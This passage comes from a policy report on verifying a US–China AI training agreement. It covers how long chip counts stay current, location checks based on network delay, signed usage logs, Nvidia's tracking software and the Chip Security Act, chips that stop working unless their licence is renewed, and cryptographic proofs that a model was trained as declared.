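| 10,000 | None | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 6 months |
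| 10,000 | 20,000 | 79 days |
| None | 20,000 | 93 days |

A state that already has a large site can finish a run within a month of the inspectors' departure, and hidden chips hardly change that. A baseline lasts much longer if the state has few chips and outsiders can restrict its supply. With 10,000 chips and little smuggling, it lasts six to nine months.

That period shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After one year, the site with 10,000 chips could therefore match today's 10^26 run in about 97 days instead of 290. The count could also be nearly three months out of date when the inspectors leave, if they relied only on a register that the prover updated every 90 days.

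The list of serial numbers stays useful for longer. Inspectors who regained access could use it to identify missing chips and ask where they had been. But operators typically replace AI chips after a few years, so the list would gradually become less useful too.

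## Chips that report their location and use

The inspectors' list of serial numbers would stay accurate longer if every chip on it regularly reported its location and how it was being used. Engineers know how to measure a chip's rough location over the internet, and Nvidia already offers software that does so. Trustworthy reports of what a chip has computed will take longer to develop. Both kinds of report come from a chip in the prover's building and travel over the prover's network, so the verifier needs the prover's consent for every report.

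### Distance from delay

A chip with a GPS receiver could report its own position, but satellite signals rarely reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommend measuring communication delay instead.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and the time that has passed. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

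maximum distance = (round-trip time / 2) × 200,000 kilometres a second.

If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A radio signal through the air is faster, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. No signal can travel faster than that, so the 1,500-kilometre limit suits a verifier who expects cheating. But real networks are slow, and IAPS expects that honest chips would often fail such a strict test, perhaps more than half the time.

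A quick answer shows that the chip is near, but a slow answer can also come from a nearby chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest host can always add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

### Detours and the spacing of servers

Each extra millisecond on the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance, and internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 kilometres between cities about 7,500 kilometres apart, which would inflate the distance estimate by almost half. IAPS also cites an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres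 apart, so that measurement can't rule out any location.

An unsigned design that builds on the IAPS work and has the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, reduces these errors. Each landmark would measure the delay about 20 times and keep the shortest result. The landmarks would also measure the delays between one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region. This calibration gives a tighter estimate than one based on the speed of light alone, but it is weaker evidence against a state because it assumes that the prover's traffic behaves like ordinary internet traffic.

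Several landmarks can narrow down the location. Suppose two of them are 1,000 kilometres apart and each reading places the chip within 600 kilometres of its landmark. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, an area 200 kilometres wide and about 660 kilometres long. A third landmark would shrink this area.

Precision therefore depends on how many landmarks are nearby. The unsigned design cites research that located computers to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks in Europe, and with similar precision using 450 in the United States. In the tests for *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the method located one chip to within 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense, but another only to within 298 kilometres where the nearest landmark was farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks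 could give good accuracy worldwide, and IAPS estimates that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That may be good enough for export control, where an official only needs to know that a chip sold to Malaysia is still in Malaysia. But a verifier of an AI agreement needs to know that the chip is still in the declared building, and 20 miles is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A state could move 10,000 chips across a city without any clear change in the readings.

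### From a key to a record of work

With usage attestation, a chip would sign statements about its activity as well as its identity. The manufacturer first puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key to confirm that the secret key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip starts, it computes a hash of each piece of system software before running it, a procedure called measured boot. It combines each new hash with the result so far:

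new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

Changing any of the programs changes the final value, and the operator cannot set the value back without restarting the chip. The chip signs this value together with a random number from the verifier, who checks that the value matches the one for approved software. Secure boot goes further and refuses to start unapproved software.

These checks cover only startup. Confidential computing then protects a program by isolating and encrypting the memory it uses, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the software while it runs. The approved software can log details of the chip's work, such as the number of operations and hashes of the code and model weights, and the chip can sign the log.

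At the example site, each chip would record about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so the logs of all 100,000 chips would total 10^26 operations after 29 days. Unlike an estimate from power meters, this count doesn't depend on a guess about how efficiently the chips worked. Baker and colleagues therefore think that features inside the chips could eventually verify a prover's claims with the smallest margin of error. But the total includes only the chips on the verifier's list, so unlisted chips could carry out a forbidden run even if every log were accurate.

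Even an accurate log needs interpretation. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to determine what a program computes, and where its model and data are, when the prover has tried to disguise them.

### Who vouches for the key

Anyone relying on a signed log has to trust the company that issued the first certificate. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, runs its integrity checks through Nvidia's own Remote Attestation Service. American officials might accept that arrangement for Nvidia chips in China, but Chinese officials checking data centres in the United States would have to take an American company's word about American chips.

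Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" of relying on the chips. They suggest that experts could scan a finished chip and compare its physical layout with the published design, which might reveal a hidden circuit. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this, and finding one is among the four research problems they list for this layer. They also call for open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, which chip companies would then have to adopt. Existing chips that prove too insecure may need replacing.

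### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. The software sends readings such as power use and how busy the chips are to Nvidia's cloud service. It also uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits.

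Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as at the example site and roughly half a per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. It has not set a start date for the requirement or explained what happens to customers who refuse. Voltgrid News says that the signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest families of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and that a chip's location does not show who is using it.

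The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026.

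*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted exported chips. The department could choose delay measurements or settle for periodic visits to the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text does not require those visits to be random, so a smuggler might prepare for them.

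The chip industry has disputed whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not comment on his account. Its announcement in November weakens the objection to tracking location, at least for customers who cooperate.

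On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

The Act would be a poor basis for a treaty between equals because it covers chips that leave the United States and would give China no information about American data centres. Another of the three bills would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would limit China's computing power but also reduce the number of new chips in China whose keys an American verifier trusts.

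### Suspected backdoors in the H20

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

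Nvidia denied the suspicion in a statement reported by Export Compliance Daily (2025), saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would also give hackers a way in. A kill switch would let an outsider disable a chip remotely. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor at the time, and China's government had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Still, Chinese officials could not easily check Nvidia's denial.

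Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that open location checks differ from a secret backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring kill switches or anything else that could hinder a chip's functioning. Nvidia's monitoring program is also open source, so customers can read its code, and it cannot switch a chip off, according to Tom's Hardware. This should reassure a buyer about the program, but not about the chip's circuits and built-in software. A Chinese official would most want to examine those, and an American company is unlikely to let a rival inspect them without a political agreement.

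### When the host blocks the messages

After a rupture, the prover can stop the reports without attacking the chips. Data centres normally block unexpected messages from outside, so in the unsigned design their owners have to configure their networks to let the landmarks' messages through. If an owner withdraws that permission, the chips keep computing but the landmarks receive no answer.

If the keys are secure, the verifier then receives no data rather than false data, and can still rely on the earlier reports. But it can't tell whether the chips are idle, broken or training a forbidden model. Some researchers propose that chips stop working unless someone outside renews a licence, so that cutting them off would also disable them.

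When only some chips stop reporting, the cause is harder to determine. Chips do break, and a prover might report that a few thousand have failed. Inspectors can ask to see those chips while the agreement lasts, but after the inspectors leave, the verifier has to judge from a distance whether the missing chips are broken or in use elsewhere.

The prover could also let some location messages through, but the results would be less precise than before because the verifier would lose control of any landmarks on the prover's territory. A chip deep inside a large country might be 2,000 kilometres from the nearest landmark abroad, and even a perfect reading from that landmark would show only that the chip was within 2,000 kilometres of it. Readings from several directions would narrow the area, but the prover could widen it again by delaying the messages.

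Chips that the prover makes itself never report to a foreign verifier. Their keys come from a company in the prover's own country, which could certify a second set of keys or sign whatever its government wanted. The unsigned design does not cover such chips. CSIS mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If that is true, a count based on Nvidia's keys would miss a large number of chips. The gap is likely to grow because, according to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there.

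### Keys in hostile hands

A prover that copied the keys could do more harm by sending false reports. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security problem of location reports, since someone with a copy could answer from somewhere else. Tee and Happel likewise warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. If the signature method were weak, someone could forge reports without the chip.

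The state being verified has more time to extract a chip's secret key than a thief has to use the one in a stolen bank card, which the owner can cancel. The state can keep thousands of identical chips for years and damage some of them in its own laboratories while learning how they work. IAPS distinguishes attackers who fear discovery from those who don't care about it, such as hostile states, and considers that protection against the second group would have to be provably secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates delay measurements in software as feasible soon, but finds that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

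Researchers have proposed two ways to make the keys less of a weak point. Tee and Happel would replace them by identifying each chip from tiny physical differences in its behaviour. In small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but they have not shown that it works on thousands of chips whose owner is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. A state could still stop the processor from reporting by blocking its messages.

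Defenders of the approach argue that it doesn't have to be perfect. Cheating on a useful scale would mean falsifying reports from thousands of chips, each with its own key, and keeping the false reports consistent for months. IAPS thinks a registry of every chip's owner and expected location would make this impractical for almost everyone except states. A single mistake could expose even a state, and so could any of the many people involved in the work.

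The cost of falsifying chips' reports is a strong deterrent to smugglers but a weak one to governments. Suppose falsifying one chip's reports took a technician a day. For 10,000 chips, that would be 10,000 working days, or about 40 people working for a year. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a site of that size costs $400 million to $500 million, so the wages would add little to the total. The number of people matters more, because 40 technicians are harder to keep quiet than four. But a flaw shared by a whole generation of chips could reduce both the work and the number of people who need to know.

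All these obstacles hinder a prover that wants to cheat while appearing to comply, but they do little against one that has already broken off relations, because it can openly block the reports and doesn't need to falsify them.

Location reports from other countries could remain useful even if the United States and China broke off relations. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, could keep reporting the location of its Nvidia chips, and if a group of chips stopped reporting, US officials would have a reason to ask where they had gone. This could slow smuggling into China and keep the last inspection's count accurate for longer. But location reports would not stop a Chinese company from renting the chips in Malaysia and using them over the internet.

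## Chips that stop working unless a licence is renewed

A state that blocks its chips' location reports faces no direct penalty, because the chips keep working. Under offline licensing, each chip would stop working unless it had a valid licence, a short signed file from an outside authority. It would need a new licence every few days or weeks. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip can check the licence without an internet connection. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the mechanism in January 2024. In the same month CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposed similar "operating licenses" for chips in data centres.

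### How a chip checks a licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into an algorithm that might run on existing chips. A licence names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The authority signs it with a secret key, and the chip's built-in software holds the matching public number. The chip then goes through these steps:

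1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If a check fails, the chip asks for another licence and does no computing until it has one.
4. If the checks succeed, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
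5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that instead cover a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. If the agreement broke down, a chip that counted only operations could be left idle to preserve its allowance for later, whereas clock cycles closely track running time.

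A chip can check a licence's signature without holding any secret, so a state that cut one open would learn nothing that helped it forge licences. To run the chips without valid licences, it would have to disable the check on each one.

### Why silence stops the computing

An ordinary remote off-switch is little use against a hostile owner, who can block the shutdown signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that lapses unless it is renewed.

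If a state breaks off contact with the licensing authority, its chips stop working once they use up their allowance, wherever they are. By contrast, a state that cuts off a power meter loses nothing, while the verifier loses its readings. A rupture would stop both countries' chips if the United States and China licensed each other's, but only China's if the United States alone held a key.

Baker and colleagues call chips that block forbidden work "compliance-locked". In one version, the verifier reads a chip's signed activity records and renews its licence only if they show no violation. A hidden data centre would have no acceptable records to send, so its chips would soon stop working. But the method works only on chips with a lock that the prover cannot break.

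### How long a licence should last

Each chip at the example site performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. To prevent an undeclared run after the last renewal, the licence must be shorter than

10^26 / (number of chips × 3.5 × 10^19) days,

which for 100,000 chips is about 29 days.

| Licence length | Operations the site could still perform | Licences per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1,825 |
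| 3 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | about 610 |
| 14 days | 4.8 × 10^25 | about 130 |
| 30 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | about 61 |

With 30-day licences, the prover could renew every chip, expel the inspectors the same day and finish a full run before the chips stopped. With three-day licences, it could complete only a tenth of the run. The verifier could also stagger the renewal of 30-day licences so that a thirtieth of them expired each day. The average chip would then have 15 days left, and the site could perform only about 5 × 10^25 operations after the inspectors were expelled.

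A three-day licence is not always short enough. A state with a million licensed chips could perform 10^26 operations in 2.9 days if it could link them all, so the right licence length depends on the state's total number of chips rather than the number at one site. If the agreement's limit fell to 10^25 operations, the example site would also need only 2.9 days to reach it.

The shorter the licence, the more likely a network fault is to shut down data centres. Under three-day licences, a four-day fault would shut down every data centre it cut off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends licences long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. In that design, each chip's renewal request is about 10 kilobytes, so the requests from the whole example site would total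 about a gigabyte. A courier could easily carry that, though the owner of an isolated data centre might worry that the file also contained other data.

Existing chips may not have enough memory to support licences that expire quickly. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip records each used licence in memory that it can write only once, and current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. That might be enough for 60 licences, or five years of monthly renewals, but probably not for 610. The chip could instead generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence containing that number. It would then need no permanent record but would have to contact the authority each time it restarted.

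### Devices that check the rules themselves

A plain licence does not limit what the chip computes, so until the allowance runs out, the prover can use the chip for weather forecasts or for a forbidden training run. Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, that would enforce the agreement's rules directly.

A sealed enclosure would hold one or more AI chips and a simpler "guarantee processor" through which all the chips' data passed. Guarantee processors could exchange signed records, add up the operations in a training run across thousands of chips, and block the run at 10^26 operations unless the state had declared it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also destroy the AI chips by blowing microscopic fuses.

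Such a device would keep enforcing the limit after a rupture without any message from the verifier, and ordinary work could continue. The time between renewals therefore matters less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each set of rules might last three months, or one month at first while engineers fix faults. The device would then lock unless its owner installed an update approved by the participating states. In three months the example site could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, so the limit would hold only if the device could recognise a forbidden run.

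A training limit is hard to enforce because a developer could divide a large system into several smaller models, train each below the limit and combine them outside the sealed devices. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model and suggest accounting for this when setting limits. Devices of this kind cannot enforce some rules. For example, they could not detect whether someone searching a program for security flaws meant to repair them or exploit them.

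### The fear of a foreign off-switch

*Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that custody of the signing key is a political question, because whoever holds the key can stop the chips. A rival could withhold licences during a trade dispute or just before a war, harming every hospital, bank and factory that relied on the chips. Other countries would suffer too. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and almost every other state uses it through foreign online services. China's government summoned Nvidia in 2025 merely because it suspected a hidden off switch, so it is very unlikely to accept a declared one without strong safeguards.

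The threat of withholding a licence could also provoke the breach it is meant to deter. If the verifier sees a suspicious reading and delays a renewal while it asks questions, a prover with three-day licences has three days to satisfy it. A government that expects to lose its data centres may prefer to break the locks on its chips at once.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. They give the agreement a value of 1 and victory in an AI race a value of 1.5, and assume a 10% chance that a race ends in a catastrophe worth nothing to either side. A state that breaks the agreement first, and would then win with probability p if catastrophe were avoided, can expect

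1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × p = 1.35p.

A state therefore benefits from breaking the agreement only if p is above about 0.74. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows how the locks could be dangerous. If one state secretly learned to defeat them and then stopped signing licence renewals, its rival's chips would halt while its own kept running, and p could rise well above 0.74. Without locks, the rival could start racing as soon as it noticed the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the dangers that led states to sign it.

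### Who signs

Supporters of licensing answer the sabotage objection mainly by sharing the power to sign licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a state's chips would stop only if all of them refused to sign. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the prover issues its own licences from a small set of chips, and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one. The prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage.

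These arrangements reduce the danger of sabotage, but some also remove the protection after a rupture.

| Who can issue a licence | Can the verifier alone stop the prover's chips? | After a rupture |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier | Yes | The chips stop |
| The prover and verifier together | Yes | The chips stop |
| Any two of the prover, the verifier and a third party | No | The chips stop unless the third party sides with the prover |
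| Either the prover or the verifier | No | The chips keep running |
| The prover, while the verifier watches | No | The chips keep running and the verifier can no longer watch |

The third arrangement looks the most promising, because neither rival could shut down the other's chips on its own and the prover could not license its own chips. But the two would have to find a third party that both trusted and neither could bully. The last arrangement is useful mainly while the agreement holds, for instance when a state says it has lost some chips. If the verifier can see that nobody has licensed the missing chips, it knows they are not running, even though it cannot inspect them.

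### Exemptions, stockpiles and home-made chips

An agreement could also protect civilian uses. Under one proposal from Petrie and colleagues, a device with a lapsed licence would fall back on basic rules that always allowed small clusters and certain approved tasks, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using its AI system while large training runs stopped. But only a device that checks rules can make this distinction, and Aarne and Petrie expect that to be too difficult for early versions. States could more easily exempt whole data centres, but after a rupture the prover could use the exempt chips for training.

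The prover might also save up licences before breaking off relations. In 2024, Petrie proposed that the authority issue each chip a new licence only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its last one. Licences tied to a fresh random number are harder to hoard, because restarting the chip invalidates any unused licence.

No licensing rule can stop a state from making chips without locks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can already limit imports of American chips or make them conditional on purchases of Chinese ones, and a foreign lock would give it another reason to do so. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state leaving an agreement this way would do so gradually, giving other states time to react. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip factories than about chips, because a chip lasts only a few years,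 while a state that had built up a supply chain could withdraw and produce chips for many years. Their draft treaty therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members but not for sales of chip-making equipment.

### What engineers have built by late 2026

Many of the parts needed for this kind of licensing already exist. Petrie's 2024 design requires a chip to verify its built-in software when it starts and to block a return to older versions, and Nvidia's H100 already does both. Petrie estimated that a working demonstration would take about three months and that, in the best case, an update could bring licensing to new and existing chips within a year. More than two years later, Nvidia's monitoring software reports on chips but cannot switch them off.

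The 2025 design aims to make the lock much harder to break. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit would check for a licence independently and block an essential function, such as addition, if it found none. Even 10,000 of them would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. But Petrie reports no prototype, and the design is mainly meant to withstand a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group, which is an easier case than a government attacking the chips openly.

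*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits that slow a chip instead of stopping it, using a simulated Nvidia A100. Some settings cut performance by up to 80% on the calculations models use to read or write text. If training slowed by as much, which the paper did not test, the 29-day run would take 145 days, so a slowdown would delay the violation without preventing it. The paper also assumes nobody can alter the circuits, and describes enforcement mechanisms in general as still largely policy proposals.

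Locks on new chips would also not affect the chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that these will keep running for a long transition period. A software update could add licensing to some of them, but their owners would have to install it before the agreement broke down, and a state that planned to break the agreement would have a strong reason to delay.

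## Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained

A government that refuses to put a foreign lock on its chips might still be willing to prove how it trained its declared models. It would have to show that the declared code and data produced the finished model, without giving a rival the code, data or model. Researchers have worked on three ways to do this: re-running samples of the training, constructing a mathematical proof, and having the chips sign a certificate.

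### Re-running samples of the training

Training consists of many small steps. In each step the chips process a batch of data, calculate how every weight should change, and update the weights. The finished weights do not show how they came about, but the developer can keep a record. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using such a record to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla*, applied the idea to rules on large training runs. A check works like this:

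1. The prover records its settings, the order of its data and the random seed, a number from which the software generates all its random choices. It also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
2. It commits to these records by handing over their hashes.
3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. Chips that both sides trust start from the earlier checkpoint, process the declared data and compare the result with the later one.

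Suppose that checkpoints divide a run of 10^26 operations into 10,000 segments and that the prover has faked 5% of them. If the verifier re-runs 60 random segments, the chance of hitting at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The 60 segments contain 6 × 10^23 operations, which 1,000 chips like those at the example site would perform in about 17 days. If the run were divided into 1,000 segments instead, re-running 60 of them would take the same chips almost six months.

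Frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill about 8,100 terabytes.

### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training, because the forger would have to run training backwards from the finished weights. Other researchers then found ways to produce false proofs with less work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two papers that describe such methods.

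A forger can join the records of different training runs and present them as a single run. Every segment is genuine except where the records meet. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, re-running 60 chosen at random has a 0.6% chance of finding it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, which makes forgery harder. The prover must commit to its random seed before training. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so the prover cannot later choose an order that supports a false account. The verifier also checks how well the model fits its most recent training data, because a model temporarily fits that data unusually well. If a checkpoint does no better on the data the prover says it has just used than on other data, the prover probably trained on something else. This test takes little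 enough computation to run on every segment. In experiments, the combined checks caught every attack known from earlier research.

Baker and colleagues warn that these checks rest on observed patterns rather than theory, so someone may invent an attack that passes them. A prover could, for example, write "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. The verifier could counter this by splitting the code into the standard parts of a training step and computing the weight changes with its own software.

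Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model learns from answers it produces during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

### Why honest results differ

An honest prover's segment may not give exactly the same result when it is rerun, because computers round their results. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. An AI chip adds millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run.

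Different types of chip also round numbers differently, so a verifier may need the same type of chip as the prover to repeat the prover's computations. This would be a problem if the prover used chips made only in its own country.

The verifier can allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues note that in some of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Alternatively, the prover can force its chips to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips by 1.6% for short texts and 8.2% for texts four times as long. Larger models often need an extra kind of exchange between chips in the same server, and for that exchange the fixed order cut the speed of the links by 64% or more.

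Faulty hardware causes further discrepancies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of about one unnoticed error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The 29-day run at the example site takes about 70 million chip-hours, so even an honest prover's record would contain roughly 700 to 7,000 errors. A prover might pass off deliberate changes as faults, and researchers still need to develop tests to distinguish the two.

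Verifiers may also want to check inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the prover must also record the seed for those choices. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove the remaining hardware variation from inference with little overhead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* warns that a prover could exploit variation in a model's outputs, so a verifier who tolerates mismatches gives the prover somewhere to hide information. The verifier can repeat a random sample of the answers rather than all of them. If the prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find a false record 96% of the time.

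### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. It works because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it.

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with n rows and n columns in the ordinary way takes n^3 multiplications. To check a claimed answer C, the verifier can pick a random list r of n numbers and test whether

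A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 3n^2 multiplications, which for n = 10,000 is 300 million instead of a trillion. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the prover could not know r when it gave its answer.

In this simple version the verifier sees all three matrices. To keep them secret, the prover commits to them, then answers random questions about them. The cryptography lets the verifier confirm that the answers fit the committed numbers without learning those numbers. Modern systems turn a whole training step into equations and link the checks from one layer of the model to the next. The prover can also derive the random questions from a hash of its own commitments, so it has no practical way to choose convenient ones. It can then write the whole proof to a file without the verifier's involvement.

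Rounding is also a problem for these proofs, which normally use exact arithmetic on whole numbers and so verify a simplified copy of the training rather than the calculation the chips performed. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, show how to construct a proof when both the prover and the verifier round. The verifier accepts an answer very close to the exact one and almost always rejects an answer outside a wider margin. Because a cheat could exploit this allowance at every layer, they work out the margins backwards from the input, so that a large error in the final answer remains detectable at each step. Their result is theoretical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing the chips' rounding rules into the proof itself, which requires about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

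### What it would cost to prove a frontier run

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which proves every step of a training run. They tested it on an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Each step, on a batch of 16 examples, took 22 minutes to prove. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps it covered.

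*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists newer systems that handle much larger models by proving less about them. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps, which adjust a small addition to a model while the original weights stay fixed. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it, but does not prove any of the training. The published times come from different hardware and settings, so they can be compared only roughly.

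| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The main calculations behind a model's score on a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds |
| Attestable | Text that a model generated | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |

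Proofs of inference have become fast. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed about 0.4 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. Attestable takes roughly a twentieth of that time per token for a larger model, though on a newer chip.

Training is much harder to prove because the work grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years. Kaizen's test network was also about 40,000 times smaller than a model with 405 billion weights.

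VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps they cover. At that ratio, the example site would need 79 years to prove its 29-day run. To finish the proof in another 29 days, the prover would need 100 million chips, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. These figures are optimistic because ordinary training changes all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from Baker and colleagues, who put the computation needed to prove a run at about 500,000 times that needed to train the model. At that ratio, the example site would need about 40,000 years.

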